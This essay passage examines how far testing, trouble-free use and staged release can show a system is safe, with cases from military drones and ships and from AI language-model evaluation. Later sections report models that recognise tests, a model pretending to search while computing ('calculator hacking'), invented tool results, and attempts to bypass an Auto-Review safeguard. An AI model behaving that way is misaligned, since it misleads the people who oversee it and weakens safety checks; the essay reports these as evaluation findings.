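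Probably no specification listed backup mode as the normal way to steer a destroyer, and a short trial might have missed a habit that captains picked up from one another. But an ordinary helmsman could have complained about the touch screen within an afternoon. The Navy had not even consulted its own human-factors experts when it modernised the system. Crews had learned what was wrong with the system by using it, but the Navy surveyed them only after the collision. Their most common comment was that they wanted mechanical controls.

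Ding's success story is the Kabul airlift of August 2021, when the US Air Force and its partners flew out more than 120,000 people. The Air Force scheduled the flights with a tool from Kessel Run, its own software unit, and the tool began to fail because it couldn't handle so many missions. Within 12 hours, the team had rehearsed changes on a separate copy, checked them with users, and then added computing capacity and compressed the display. Brian Beachkofski, who led the unit, told Ding that such a repair would have been impossible if the software had reached users only in one big release. The programme that Kessel Run replaced still had little contact with users a decade after its 2006 contract.

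A load test could have found this fault just by simulating several times the usual number of flights. Kabul instead shows that developers who already know their users can make repairs quickly. The stakes were also lower than on the Vincennes, because a scheduling error might have sent a plane off without refuelling support and forced it to land somewhere that would not accept its passengers. Ding cautions that this was a single mission, and that continuous delivery may be wrong for nuclear command and control.

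### Early feedback and early fielding

Ding's cases support early user feedback much more strongly than early fielding. With early feedback, operators try mock-ups and prototypes while the design can still change, and if something fails, they lose a day. With early fielding, operators depend on the unfinished system for real work. Advocates of "agile" development tend to treat the two as the same thing, because a team that releases software often usually gets both. But the Patriot and the McCain's steering system had been in use for some time before their accidents, and their operators had no way to get complaints to a designer who could still act on them.

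A squadron gives feedback when it tries an early mission planner in an exercise. It may learn similar lessons by flying a combat mission with the same version, but the consequences of learning each one are worse.

Early feedback has limits. Ding admits that even well-consulted operators may not foresee every situation, and he cites Rebecca Slayton's finding that missile defence software needs very different settings in field tests and in real use. A trial can therefore approve settings that won't be used in combat. The acquisition expert Eric Lofgren suggested an intermediate course for the McCain's steering system. The Navy could have tried it on smaller ships, collected feedback continuously, and moved to larger ships only after extensive testing. This would still have been fielding, but the Navy could have heard complaints before installing the system on its destroyers.

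### Drones and jamming in Ukraine

In Ukraine, the enemy changes the conditions while a trial is under way. Oleksii Vyskub, the first deputy defence minister, said Ukrainian drones often get an update every three months before returning to combat (Business Insider, *Western arms makers are lining up to test their weapons*, 2026). A six-month test programme would therefore approve a drone already about two updates old. Vyskub complained that many Western firms change their products only after extensive testing and review, and he could think of just one ready to match Ukraine's pace.

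Some changes take less than three months. The American arms maker Anduril says its staff work beside Ukrainian users and send software updates in real time. RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* describes small piloted drones, shown by Ukrainian manufacturers, with interchangeable parts and radio frequencies that let units adapt them quickly as conditions at the front change. If Russian forces learn to jam one frequency, a crew with such a drone can switch to another without waiting for a new aircraft.

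Many imported drones did badly in these conditions. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* (November 2025) reports that Anduril sent about 40 Ghost reconnaissance drones early in the war, and that they struggled with Russian jamming. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the company had misunderstood how terrain and satellite navigation jamming could ruin a flight plan. Anduril's spokesperson, Shannon Prior, replied that everyone had trouble with jamming at first. She said an updated model, the Ghost X, reached the front in December 2023 and proved that Anduril had learned from the earlier problems.

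The drone maker Skydio sent hundreds of its most capable drones to Ukraine, where they went off course and got lost under jamming, and the company went back to build a new fleet, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in Ukrainska Pravda's *US worried its drones failed to turn tide in Ukraine* (2024). The Journal's sources also found small American drones expensive and hard to repair, the Kyiv Independent reported. AeroVironment, an older manufacturer, objected to being included in the Journal's article. It said in *Switchblade's Success in Ukraine* (2024) that thousands of its systems were working there despite the jamming, though its evidence was largely its own account of user feedback.

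Some of these failures were avoidable, because jamming was a known threat and a company can switch off satellite navigation on a test range and see whether its drone gets home. Reproducing the strength and variety of Russian jamming would have been much harder, as would guessing how it would change once Russian operators had seen the drone. Even so, Shield AI, a California start-up, showed in Ukraine in August 2024 that its drones could withstand jamming, and Ukraine then asked for hundreds, according to *American Drone Startup Notches Rare Victory in Ukraine* (Somerville, 2024).

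Drones already in use at the front still needed ordinary flight tests. Anduril had sent about 100 of its Altius drones to Ukraine by the end of 2023, yet two Altius drones crashed in US Air Force tests in Florida in November 2025, one after falling 8,000 feet. In January 2025, a Ghost X spun out of control during an exercise in Germany because of what Anduril called a rotor problem that it had since fixed. The company told Reuters that these were isolated examples among hundreds of tests and that Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours, but it gave no results for those hours. Its chief executive, Brian Schimpf, suggested to Semafor that a company disrupting an industry should expect such bad news, which may be partly true but does not explain the crashes.

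There are no good public figures for how often these drones succeed or get lost. Ukraine's armed forces restrict information about the effectiveness of weapons, so the public numbers come from manufacturers, leaks and unnamed officials. One of the few official figures comes from Mykhailo Fedorov, then a deputy prime minister, who said that 96 percent of the million drones sent to the front in 2024 were Ukrainian-made. That fits the idea that nearby manufacturers learn faster, but price and supply could also explain it.

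The dispute over the HX-2, a strike drone from the German company Helsing, shows how hard it is to learn from such figures. In January 2026 Bloomberg reported on an internal German defence ministry presentation about front-line tests by a Ukrainian drone unit. The drones had failed at launch and lacked promised AI functions, according to Espreso's *Ukraine suspends orders for Helsing's AI drones following battlefield test setbacks* (2026). UAS Vision's *Ukraine Holds Off New Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Setbacks* reports that people familiar with the trials also said jamming disrupted the link between drone and operator. Militarnyi's *WELT* article cites German and American press reports that only 25 percent of the drones launched in the unit's tests and that accuracy was 35 percent.

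Helsing rejected the claim of frequent launch failures. Helsing (2026) said that the unit that tested the HX-2 had requested over 1,000 more, and that Ukraine had approved the drone for use at the front. A German defence ministry spokeswoman said the ministry's management had neither reviewed nor approved the presentation, according to the Kyiv Post. Helsing also told the broadcaster DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment. If so, the sample is too small to support the critics' percentages, and it gives only weak support to the company's own statement that the tests were successful.

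Even if the reports are right, the jamming was the only problem whose discovery depended much on being near the Russians. The sources blamed the failed launches on mechanical problems with the catapult, which soldiers could have discovered on a range. Someone could have found the missing functions by comparing the drone with the contract. Operators also disliked the rigid touch controls, which forced them into risky manoeuvres. A trial with ordinary crews would probably have revealed this, as it would have on the McCain.

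Ukraine now offers foreign companies a more orderly way to learn from battlefield use. In July 2025 Brave1, a state-backed defence technology group, started "Test in Ukraine", a programme that tries foreign prototypes on the battlefield and sends their makers detailed reports to help improve them, Desmarais (2025) reported for Euronews. Kohanets reported in *Ukraine's Brave1 Program Attracts 45 Foreign Firms to Trial Drones* that Brave1 had 45 applications from foreign companies by 11 August. By May 2026 hundreds had applied and dozens were testing.

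Once a company in the programme has a permit, its product goes first to a proving ground with near-combat conditions, not to the battlefield as Ukraine's advertising suggests. Soldiers with combat experience recommend changes there. Only some companies then get data from the front, Business Insider reported. The British start-up Occam brought AI software on European-made equipment and learned from early feedback that the software worked but the equipment didn't suit the front line. Brave1 introduced Occam to Ukrainian manufacturers, and its software was on their drones before it went into battle, so no unit had to depend on the wrong drone.

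Ukraine also tests its own manufacturers' drones before buying them. Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* describes a 2026 trial that put AI-guided drones from seven companies through the same scenario. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Two hits in three attempts counted as a pass, and six of the seven companies passed. This standard is low, since a drone that hits half the time has an even chance of passing, so a pass leaves much to be learned at the front. But the standard is explicit, and fielding a drone that can't hit a vehicle on a range would teach Ukraine little.

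Another trial compared nine Ukrainian manufacturers' reconnaissance drones, which the army wants as replacements for the Mavic, a small Chinese civilian drone. The testers measured resistance to jamming, video link quality and flight time, according to UNN's *Mavic alternatives tested in Ukraine*. The army wants drones that can fly for at least 60 minutes, work without GPS, and have controls familiar enough that soldiers won't need long retraining. Manufacturers that failed to qualify received advice on what to improve, as LB.ua's *Brave1 та Міноборони випробували українські аналоги Mavic від девяти виробників* (2026) reports.

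These requirements reflect what soldiers learned from using the Mavic as jamming increased and drones could strike a wider area. Testers who had never seen the front would have had to guess at them. This is probably the best argument for learning in the field, but it doesn't require fielding an untested drone. An army can learn from the equipment it already has and build the lessons into the trial for its next drone. That trial will still reflect last season's jamming, so the final adjustments have to happen in use.

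### What customers did with GPT-3

OpenAI began offering its language model GPT-3 through an API in June 2020, at first to a small group of customers. It had worried most about influence operations, which are covert attempts to shape public opinion, and had set up its rules and monitoring mainly to catch misleading political content and malware. Within two years it had stopped hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) lists examples including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

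OpenAI wrote that it had failed to anticipate some of this misuse, and had anticipated some but underestimated how common it would be. A realistic trial could have helped with the unanticipated misuse, since a tester who knew the spam business might well have asked GPT-3 to advertise a fake cure and seen that it could. But a trial would not have shown how many people wanted such an advertisement, because invited testers are not representative of spammers. A company needs that number to decide which abuses to watch for, and can get it only from a large body of ordinary customers.

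Customers also changed OpenAI's mind about one of its safeguards. The company had limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at once because people in earlier influence operations had written long misleading texts by hand. It then ran a pilot study of long-form writing, which it was exploring with a small number of customers, and found that the limits had little effect on how often users broke its rules. It came to suspect that short posts spreading or promoting misleading content could be the greater risk. OpenAI needed real customers to learn this, but not many, and it did not have to remove the limit for everyone first.

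OpenAI found that existing academic benchmarks often missed the problems it was seeing. Some covered a single topic, such as gender bias about occupations, and some used multiple-choice questions although customers were asking the model to write. In response, OpenAI built new tests and automatic filters, and it also used the filters to clean its training data. As with the Mavic trials, what people learned from one system in use went into the checks on later ones.

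The evidence comes from OpenAI, which sold the product and gave no breakdown of the cases it had stopped. It could also count only the misuse it detected, so the mix of known cases is weak evidence of how common the hidden ones were. However, OpenAI had designed its monitoring to find the abuses it feared most, so any bias should have been towards political content and malware. That makes the variety of other misuse it found more convincing.

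OpenAI also admitted mistakes that it could have found without two years of customer use. It treated GPT-3 as an internal research project at first, so it filtered toxic material out of the training data less aggressively than it might have. It was also slow to deal with some misuse because it had no clear policy. A review before the first customer had access could have caught the filtering problem and probably some of the gaps in its policy.

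## How much trouble-free use proves

If nothing serious goes wrong while a system is in use, how much that proves depends on how many times people have used it and how rare its failures have to be.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each use, and that one failure makes the next no more or less likely. A single use goes well with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* uses in a row all go well with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were high, a long run without failures would be very unlikely. By convention, statisticians reject any value of *p* that would have given the run less than a 5 percent chance, and say with 95 percent confidence that the true value is among the rest.

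The highest value they can't reject solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is nearly equal to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, a system with no failures in 1,000 trials could still have a failure rate as high as 0.3 percent, or one use in 333.

An army might accept that rate in a cheap drone, but it would be far too high for some failures of a popular AI model. If people use a model 1.2 billion times a week and it fails once in a million uses, it fails 1,200 times a week. A test of 1,000 prompts would miss such a fault 999 times out of 1,000. To show that the rate is no higher than one in a million, testers would need three million trials without a failure.

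### An even chance of lasting as long again

The rule of three gives an upper limit for the failure rate, but people who depend on a system usually want to know how likely it is to keep working. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, worked this out for software that has run for *T* hours without failing. They assumed failures occur at random at a constant average rate of *r* per hour. The chance of running *T* hours without a failure is then e^(−*rT*), where e is about 2.718.

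Nobody knows *r*, so they used Bayes' theorem, which describes how to revise a belief in the light of evidence. They imagined an observer who starts out ignorant and gives every possible value of *r* the same weight. Each clean hour counts against the high values, because they would probably have produced a failure by now. After *T* hours, the weight on each value is *T*e^(−*rT*), where the *T* in front makes the weights add up to 1. If the rate is *r*, the system survives another *t* hours with probability e^(−*rt*). Averaging this over all the possible rates gives the observer's chance of *t* more clean hours:

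P = ∫ e^(−*rt*) × *T*e^(−*rT*) d*r* = *T* / (*T* + *t*)

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. When *t* equals *T*, P is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without trouble therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. It has a 91 percent chance of lasting 100 more hours, but only a 10 percent chance of lasting 9,000. An observer who wants an even chance of a billion clean hours has to watch a billion clean hours first.

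Giving every failure rate the same weight is a crude way to represent ignorance, since it makes a rate between one and two failures an hour as likely as a rate below one. Littlewood and Strigini admitted that this was rather unrealistic, because engineers usually know something about the software they test. So they asked what an engineer would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that a program had an even chance of running a million hours without one. In one of their examples, the engineer must already have put that chance at 46 percent. The test raised it by four points, so the rest of the engineer's confidence needed some other justification.

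A developer's past record is one possible justification. By a similar argument, if a method has succeeded in all *n* earlier projects, an observer with no prior knowledge should expect it to succeed next time with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). By this formula, an AI company that had released eight models without a disaster would have a 90 percent chance of avoiding one with the ninth. Even this estimate assumes that the ninth model resembles the other eight, and Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

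### Rates too low to test

Littlewood and Strigini were thinking of systems such as airliners, which are commonly required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. This requirement is reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

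In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test for rates like this. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission would run for ten billion hours, on average, before it failed. With one copy on test, the expected wait for the first failure would be 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still be 114 years, and a single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

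They found one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but that testers can run quickly. A flight computer handles about ten inputs a second, so a test can hardly go faster than a real flight. If a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the same demonstration would take about 16 months. Language models are closer to the second case, because a company can run many copies at once and test them on far more prompts than any one customer would send.

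Butler and Finelli noted that testers must also decide whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. No one will read three million chatbot answers, so a company must use another model to grade them. If the grader misses half of the harmful answers, finding none in three million is only as much evidence of safety as finding none in 1.5 million with a perfect grader.

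Writing from Britain's defence laboratory, Ashmore argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. This is compatible with Butler and Finelli's result, which concerns only extremely low failure rates.

Regulators have generally responded by relying less on the software or by asking for a different kind of evidence. British nuclear guidance in the early 1990s did not let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Demonstrating that level is feasible, since the rule of three requires 30,000 trials without a failure, and designers who needed greater reliability could add a separate safety mechanism. Civil aviation authorities set no numerical limit for software errors and relied on good engineering practice.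 IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but also includes a warning that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out.

Some software is very reliable. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year. Their operators could know this because so many switches had been running for so long. Even so, the network had a large outage on 15 January 1990.

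### Fixing faults as they appear

Littlewood and Strigini's formula applies to a system that nobody changes. Under fly-fix-fly, the failure rate should fall with each repair. How fast it falls depends on how widely the faults vary in how often they cause failures. A fault that causes a failure every week will probably appear before one that causes a failure every century, so the first repairs help most. Later faults take longer to find, and repairing them reduces the failure rate less.

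E. N. Adams found an extreme version of this in data on large IBM systems, published in 1984. According to Littlewood and Strigini, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A single customer will almost certainly never encounter a particular fault of this kind. But if a program contains 500 of them and 10,000 customers run it around the clock, the customers together will encounter one nearly three times a day, and each repair will prevent only one five-hundredth of these errors. For some large systems, Adams's data also suggested that reliability eventually stops improving, because the next repair is as likely to do harm as good.

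Engineers describe the improvement with reliability growth models. A common one for military equipment is the Crow-AMSAA model, named after the statistician Larry Crow and the Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity:

N(*t*) = λ*t*^β

N(*t*) is the number of failures expected by the time the equipment has run for *t* hours in total. The constant λ (lambda) is the number expected in the first hour, and β (beta) describes the trend. Failures become less frequent if β is below 1, continue at the same rate if it is 1, and become more frequent if it is above 1. The current failure rate is the slope of N(*t*), λβ*t*^(β−1).

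Suppose a new drone has 20 failures in its first 100 flight hours and a total of 40 by 400 hours. The failures doubled while the hours quadrupled, so β = ln 2 / ln 4 = 0.5. Since the curve passes through 20 failures at 100 hours, λ = 2. The slope at *t* hours is then one failure every √*t* hours.

| Total flight hours | Failures so far | Flight hours per failure at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 10 |
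| 400 | 40 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

The drone keeps improving, but every tenfold gain in reliability takes a hundred times as much flying. The army has to go through 2,000 failures to reach 1,000 hours between failures, and someone bears the harm from each one.

Real data can look much like this. Littlewood and Strigini tabulated failures from tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A Crow-AMSAA curve through those two points has a β of about 0.48.

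Reliability growth models can't establish very low failure rates either. Butler and Finelli fitted a growth model to data from six experimental programs and extended the trend to the reliability required of a flight computer. Finding just the last bug that had to be removed to reach that level would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. They also had to assume that the trend would continue far beyond the data.

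β can be below 1 even when the equipment hasn't improved, because users learn to avoid the functions that fail. The crews of the John S. McCain did this when they switched off the steering touch screen, which would have reduced the count of touch-screen failures without making the ship safer. Most growth models also assume that every repair works, or average out the ones that don't.

### When the record stops applying

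An update makes a system partly new, so some of its old record no longer counts. Littlewood and Strigini argued that after a fix, engineers can't be confident that the software is even as reliable as it was before the last failure unless they are confident that the fix added no new fault. The only way Littlewood and Strigini saw to gain that confidence was to run the new version for a long time without trouble.

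On the strictest view, *T* therefore returns to zero with every update. A Ukrainian drone updated every three months would never have more than three months of evidence. This seems too strict if the update changes only the radio, because the airframe's record still counts. Carrying the record over from one AI model to the next is harder, since training can affect a model's answers on subjects nobody meant to change.

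Trials also provide less evidence when they resemble each other. Suppose testers try 100 prompts on a model ten times each, and the model never fails. If the prompt largely determines whether the model fails, the testers have learned little more than they would have by trying each prompt once, and the upper limit on the failure rate is closer to 3 percent than to 0.3 percent. Failures in real use cluster for the same reason. Once somebody posts a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, thousands of people can copy it the next day.

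Backups have a similar problem. In experiments where separate teams wrote versions of the same program, combining the versions improved reliability much less than it would have if they had failed independently, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. A company that uses one language model to check another should probably expect the same, especially if it trained both on similar data.

The failure rate also depends on where people use the system. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of operating systems, whose reliability differs greatly from one site to another. They wrote that nobody could yet predict software's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

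It is doubtful that a system facing an opponent has a fixed failure rate to measure. The rule of three assumes that inputs arrive more or less by chance, but an enemy looks for inputs that cause failure and repeats them. If Russian operators find a frequency that brings down a certain drone, *p* could go from nearly zero to nearly one in a week without any change to the drone. Soldiers would get no warning of this from the drone's record, even if it were long and perfectly accurate.

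Some AI models can recognise when they are being tested, which adds another difficulty. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, mentioned being tested in its written reasoning much more often than its predecessor did. Transformer reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction. More trials would not have solved the problem, because a model that behaves well whenever it notices a test can pass any number of them.

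### Forecasting rare answers from a small sample

The rule of three considers only whether the system failed in each trial. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each trial by using the partial randomness in how language models choose their words. The same prompt might get a refusal 999 times and dangerous instructions once. They call the chance of a bad answer the prompt's *elicitation probability*. In an ordinary test, a prompt with a one-in-a-thousand chance usually looks the same as one with a one-in-a-billion chance, because neither is likely to produce a bad answer on the first try.

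An attacker can exploit the difference by repeating a prompt. If the prompt produces a bad answer one time in a thousand, 3,000 attempts give him about a 95 percent chance of getting at least one. This is the rule of three applied in reverse.

Most of the danger comes from the worst prompts, so the researchers, most of whom work at Anthropic, studied how much worse the worst prompt gets as the number of prompts grows. Let Q(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* reaches. They found that −ln Q(*n*) tends to fall as a power of *n*, which means that each tenfold increase in *n* multiplies −ln Q(*n*) by roughly the same factor. They estimated this factor from the ten worst prompts in a small test, then extended the trend to the number of prompts expected in use.

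In an invented example, the worst of 100 prompts gets a bad answer once in 10,000 tries (10^−4), and the worst of 1,000 prompts gets one once in 1,000 tries (10^−3). The size of the exponent falls from 4 to 3, which is a factor of three quarters. Multiplying by three quarters again gives 2.25, so the worst of 10,000 prompts should get a bad answer about once in 180 tries, and by the same step the worst of 100,000 should get one about once in 50. A company that had tested only 1,000 prompts could then expect customers to find a much more dangerous prompt.

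To check the forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of up to 1,000 and compared them with what happened in separate samples of up to 90,000. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72 percent across all the settings.

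The average error was about 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off. Most of the probabilities were tiny, which makes large ratios easier to get. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method. Low forecasts matter because they could lead a company to release a model it should have held back.

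Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers collected whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword that indicated a bad answer. In 75 percent of cases, the method correctly predicted when the worst prompt would get a bad answer more than half the time. The researchers also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions, with an average error of five percentage points, though a model might act differently in other settings.

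The method addresses the small size of a test, but not changing conditions or determined opponents. The researchers took the prompts for making and checking the forecasts from the same source, and the simulated attackers did not adapt. The researchers also never forecast more than a thousandfold increase, whereas popular models handle billions of prompts a day. They expect the trend to continue at that scale, but checking would have been too expensive.

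*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a more efficient way to measure the small probabilities themselves. The researchers alter a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers much more often, then correct for the change. For example, if an answer is 100,000 times as likely in the unsafe version, each appearance counts as one hundred-thousandth of an occurrence. A few samples can then give an estimate that would otherwise take millions. But the technique works on one prompt at a time, so testers still have to guess which prompts people will use.

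### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to avoid that guess by taking prompts from its own customers. Three of its researchers published an early version, called production evaluations, in December 2025, and its successor, Deployment Simulation, followed in June 2026. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the newer method. The team removes identifying details from recent ChatGPT conversations, deletes the old model's last reply and has the unreleased model write a new one. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as disallowed sexual content or a false claim to have finished a task. If the company releases the new model, the team runs the same checks on real conversations to see how accurate the forecast was.

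OpenAI tried this on several models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to its paper *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while OpenAI's existing test, a collection of deliberately difficult prompts, did so in seven.

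The simulation did less well against the simple assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.2. Its forecasts were closer in 11 of the 20 categories but no more accurate on average. Among the 11 categories that changed a lot, they were closer in eight. A company most needs to forecast these categories, but it can't know in advance which they will be.

The simulation's forecasts varied in accuracy. GPT-5.2 had misstated or invented the results of its tools 65 times per 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast a rate of 198 for GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 207. The forecast was much less accurate for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while pretending to search. GPT-5.2 had done this 11 times per 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast a fall to 1.7, but the rate rose to 35, about 21 times the forecast.

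Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live service. They calculate that the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 with a perfect copy of the service. This is encouraging because a company can correct its own software more easily than it can predict what its customers will ask.

The team registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release in March 2026, then improved the simulation and replaced them on 20 April, when people had been using the model for weeks. Nobody on the team looked at the results until the following day, so hindsight can't have shaped the new forecasts. But a company deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the first set.

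Using real conversations also makes a test harder for a model to recognise. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled about 5 percent of the real conversations and about 5 percent of the simulated ones as tests, but it recognised almost all of the conventional tests.

Using recent conversations also helped. When the team used public chats from 2023 and 2024 instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. OpenAI had expected a larger error, because people use AI differently now and those who volunteered their chats may have left out the sensitive ones. The rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under a single model than it changed when the next model arrived.

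The method is weakest on rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. At 1.2 billion uses a week, a failure just below that limit would happen almost 6,000 times a week. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of a million, but would happen 120 times a week at that volume. OpenAI therefore still relies on adversarial tests to look for the rarest and most serious failures.

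OpenAI has since used the method on AI agents, where the simulation must also imitate the files and websites an agent uses. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it simulated more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* relays the company's finding that Astra never tried to get around a safeguard called Auto-Review, whereas the previous model's rate was 5 percent. This is a large improvement, but even if every task gave Astra an opportunity, the rule of three allows a rate as high as one attempt in 18,000 tasks, or more than 50 attempts a week at a company that runs a million tasks a week.

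## Limiting exposure and noticing failures

Users will find many of the faults that testers miss, but the developer can decide how many people are using the system when that happens. A staged release, like the one OpenAI used for GPT-2, keeps that number small at first. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) says developers use the time between stages to watch for malicious users and study possible harms. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends staged release for general-purpose AI because it leaves more time to look for problems and may limit the harm when one appears.

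A staged release is therefore a way to buy information cheaply. How cheaply depends on whether anyone reports the failures.

### What a small release saves

Suppose people use a system *r* times a day, each use fails with probability *p*, and each failure has a chance *q* of being reported to the developer. On average, the system will fail 1/*q* times by the time the first report arrives, just as it takes an average of six rolls of a die to get a six. If *q* is one in 100, that is an average of 100 failures.

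This number doesn't depend on *r*, so a smaller release doesn't reduce the failures that occur before the first report. It only spreads them over a longer period. The saving comes afterwards, while engineers are working on the fix and people are still using the system. If the fix takes *D* days, the system fails another *rpD* times, so

expected failures = 1/*q* + *rpD*

Suppose a system fails once in 10,000 uses and a fix takes three days. It will fail 300 times before the fix if it gets 1 million uses a day, and 30,000 times if it gets 100 million.

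| Uses a day | Chance that a failure is reported | Average wait for the first report | Failures by the first report | Failures during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 100 | 1 day | 100 | 300 |
| 100 million | 1 in 100 | 14 minutes | 100 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 days | 100,000 | 300 |
| 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 10 days | 100,000 | 30,000 |

The small release prevents almost 99 percent of the failures when users report one failure in 100, but less than a quarter when they report one in 100,000.

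Even that is optimistic, because no company would keep a release small for 1,000 days while it waited for a complaint. Suppose it moves to the next stage after a week if nobody has complained. The system will have failed 700 times by then, but there is less than a 1 percent chance that anyone will have reported a failure. The company would probably release the faulty system to everyone, believing that the first stage had gone well.

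The rule of three shows how long a stage should last. To have a 95 percent chance of receiving at least one report, the company must wait long enough to expect about three reports. That takes three days in the table's first row and more than eight years in the third.

In real releases, one complaint rarely convinces anybody. If engineers act only on the tenth, the system will have failed 10/*q* times by then. The failure rate may also differ between the first users and everyone else.

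*Automating Staged Rollout with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) models the pace of a staged rollout as a trade-off between downtime and delay. Exposing fewer users to defects in the early stages causes less downtime, but the team takes longer to find all the defects. According to the paper, one schedule is unlikely to suit every organisation, because some tolerate downtime better and others tolerate delay better.

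### Boeing's small drones

Fly-fix-fly can still be a good method when a crash is cheap and everyone sees it. Buse and Kraus, who work on aircraft safety at Boeing, recommend it in *Embracing “Fly Fix Fly”* for small unmanned prototypes, which a team can fly without first doing years of costly analysis. They would use it only where the risk to people is acceptable, after the team has assessed that risk and reduced the number of people exposed to it.

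They describe four crashes involving three kinds of drone. One was a scale model of a possible hypersonic aircraft, made of carbon-fibre tubes, foam board and 3D-printed mounts. On its first flight, in May 2020, the pilot lost track of which way it was pointing, and it crashed in a vacant desert lot. The lessons included painting the model to make its orientation easier to see, and never having the pilot also run the test.

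Another drone, Dominator, weighed about 80 pounds and took off from a rack on top of a moving truck. It had flown seven times without trouble. Before the eighth flight, the team saw farm workers in a field near the runway and moved the flight path so the drone wouldn't pass over them. Last-minute discussion of the new path distracted the team, the engine began to overheat while the truck waited, and someone sent the truck off before the team had finished its checks. A single on/off button on a screen set the drone to full power. According to the logs, the command went on and then off again, probably because the operator double-clicked. The drone hit the side of the truck and slid down the runway upside down.

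In the model's terms, *q* was close to one, because a whole team was watching and the drone was sending back data. No further failures occurred during the delay, because the drone didn't fly again until the team had made its corrections. The damage from each fault was therefore limited to roughly one small aircraft. Moving the flight path also kept the farm workers out of the experiment, although the truck still had a driver. Buse and Kraus mention no injuries.

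The team redesigned the button and wrote more detailed instructions, but a second Dominator crashed a few months later. Investigators found no single cause. The drone was about 8 percent heavier than on any earlier flight, the wind was near the limit, and the team again included inexperienced people. Schedule pressure, real or perceived, was the most common theme across all four crashes. Separate parts of the company had developed and tested the drones, so Buse and Kraus most want a single organisation to test all of them and keep the lessons in one place.

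They also claim, without giving figures, that the savings in time and money far outweighed the cost of the wrecks and that later prototypes crashed less often. The first claim is easy to believe for a foam model, but harder to believe for aircraft that carry expensive payloads.

### Unrecorded resets in the F-35

F-35 fighters are in much wider use than Boeing's prototypes, but the services have poorer records of one of the F-35's faults. The aircraft's mission systems, the electronics a pilot relies on to fight, sometimes become unstable in flight, and the pilot may have to reset them. This could have severe consequences in combat, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, part of the test office's March 2026 annual report.

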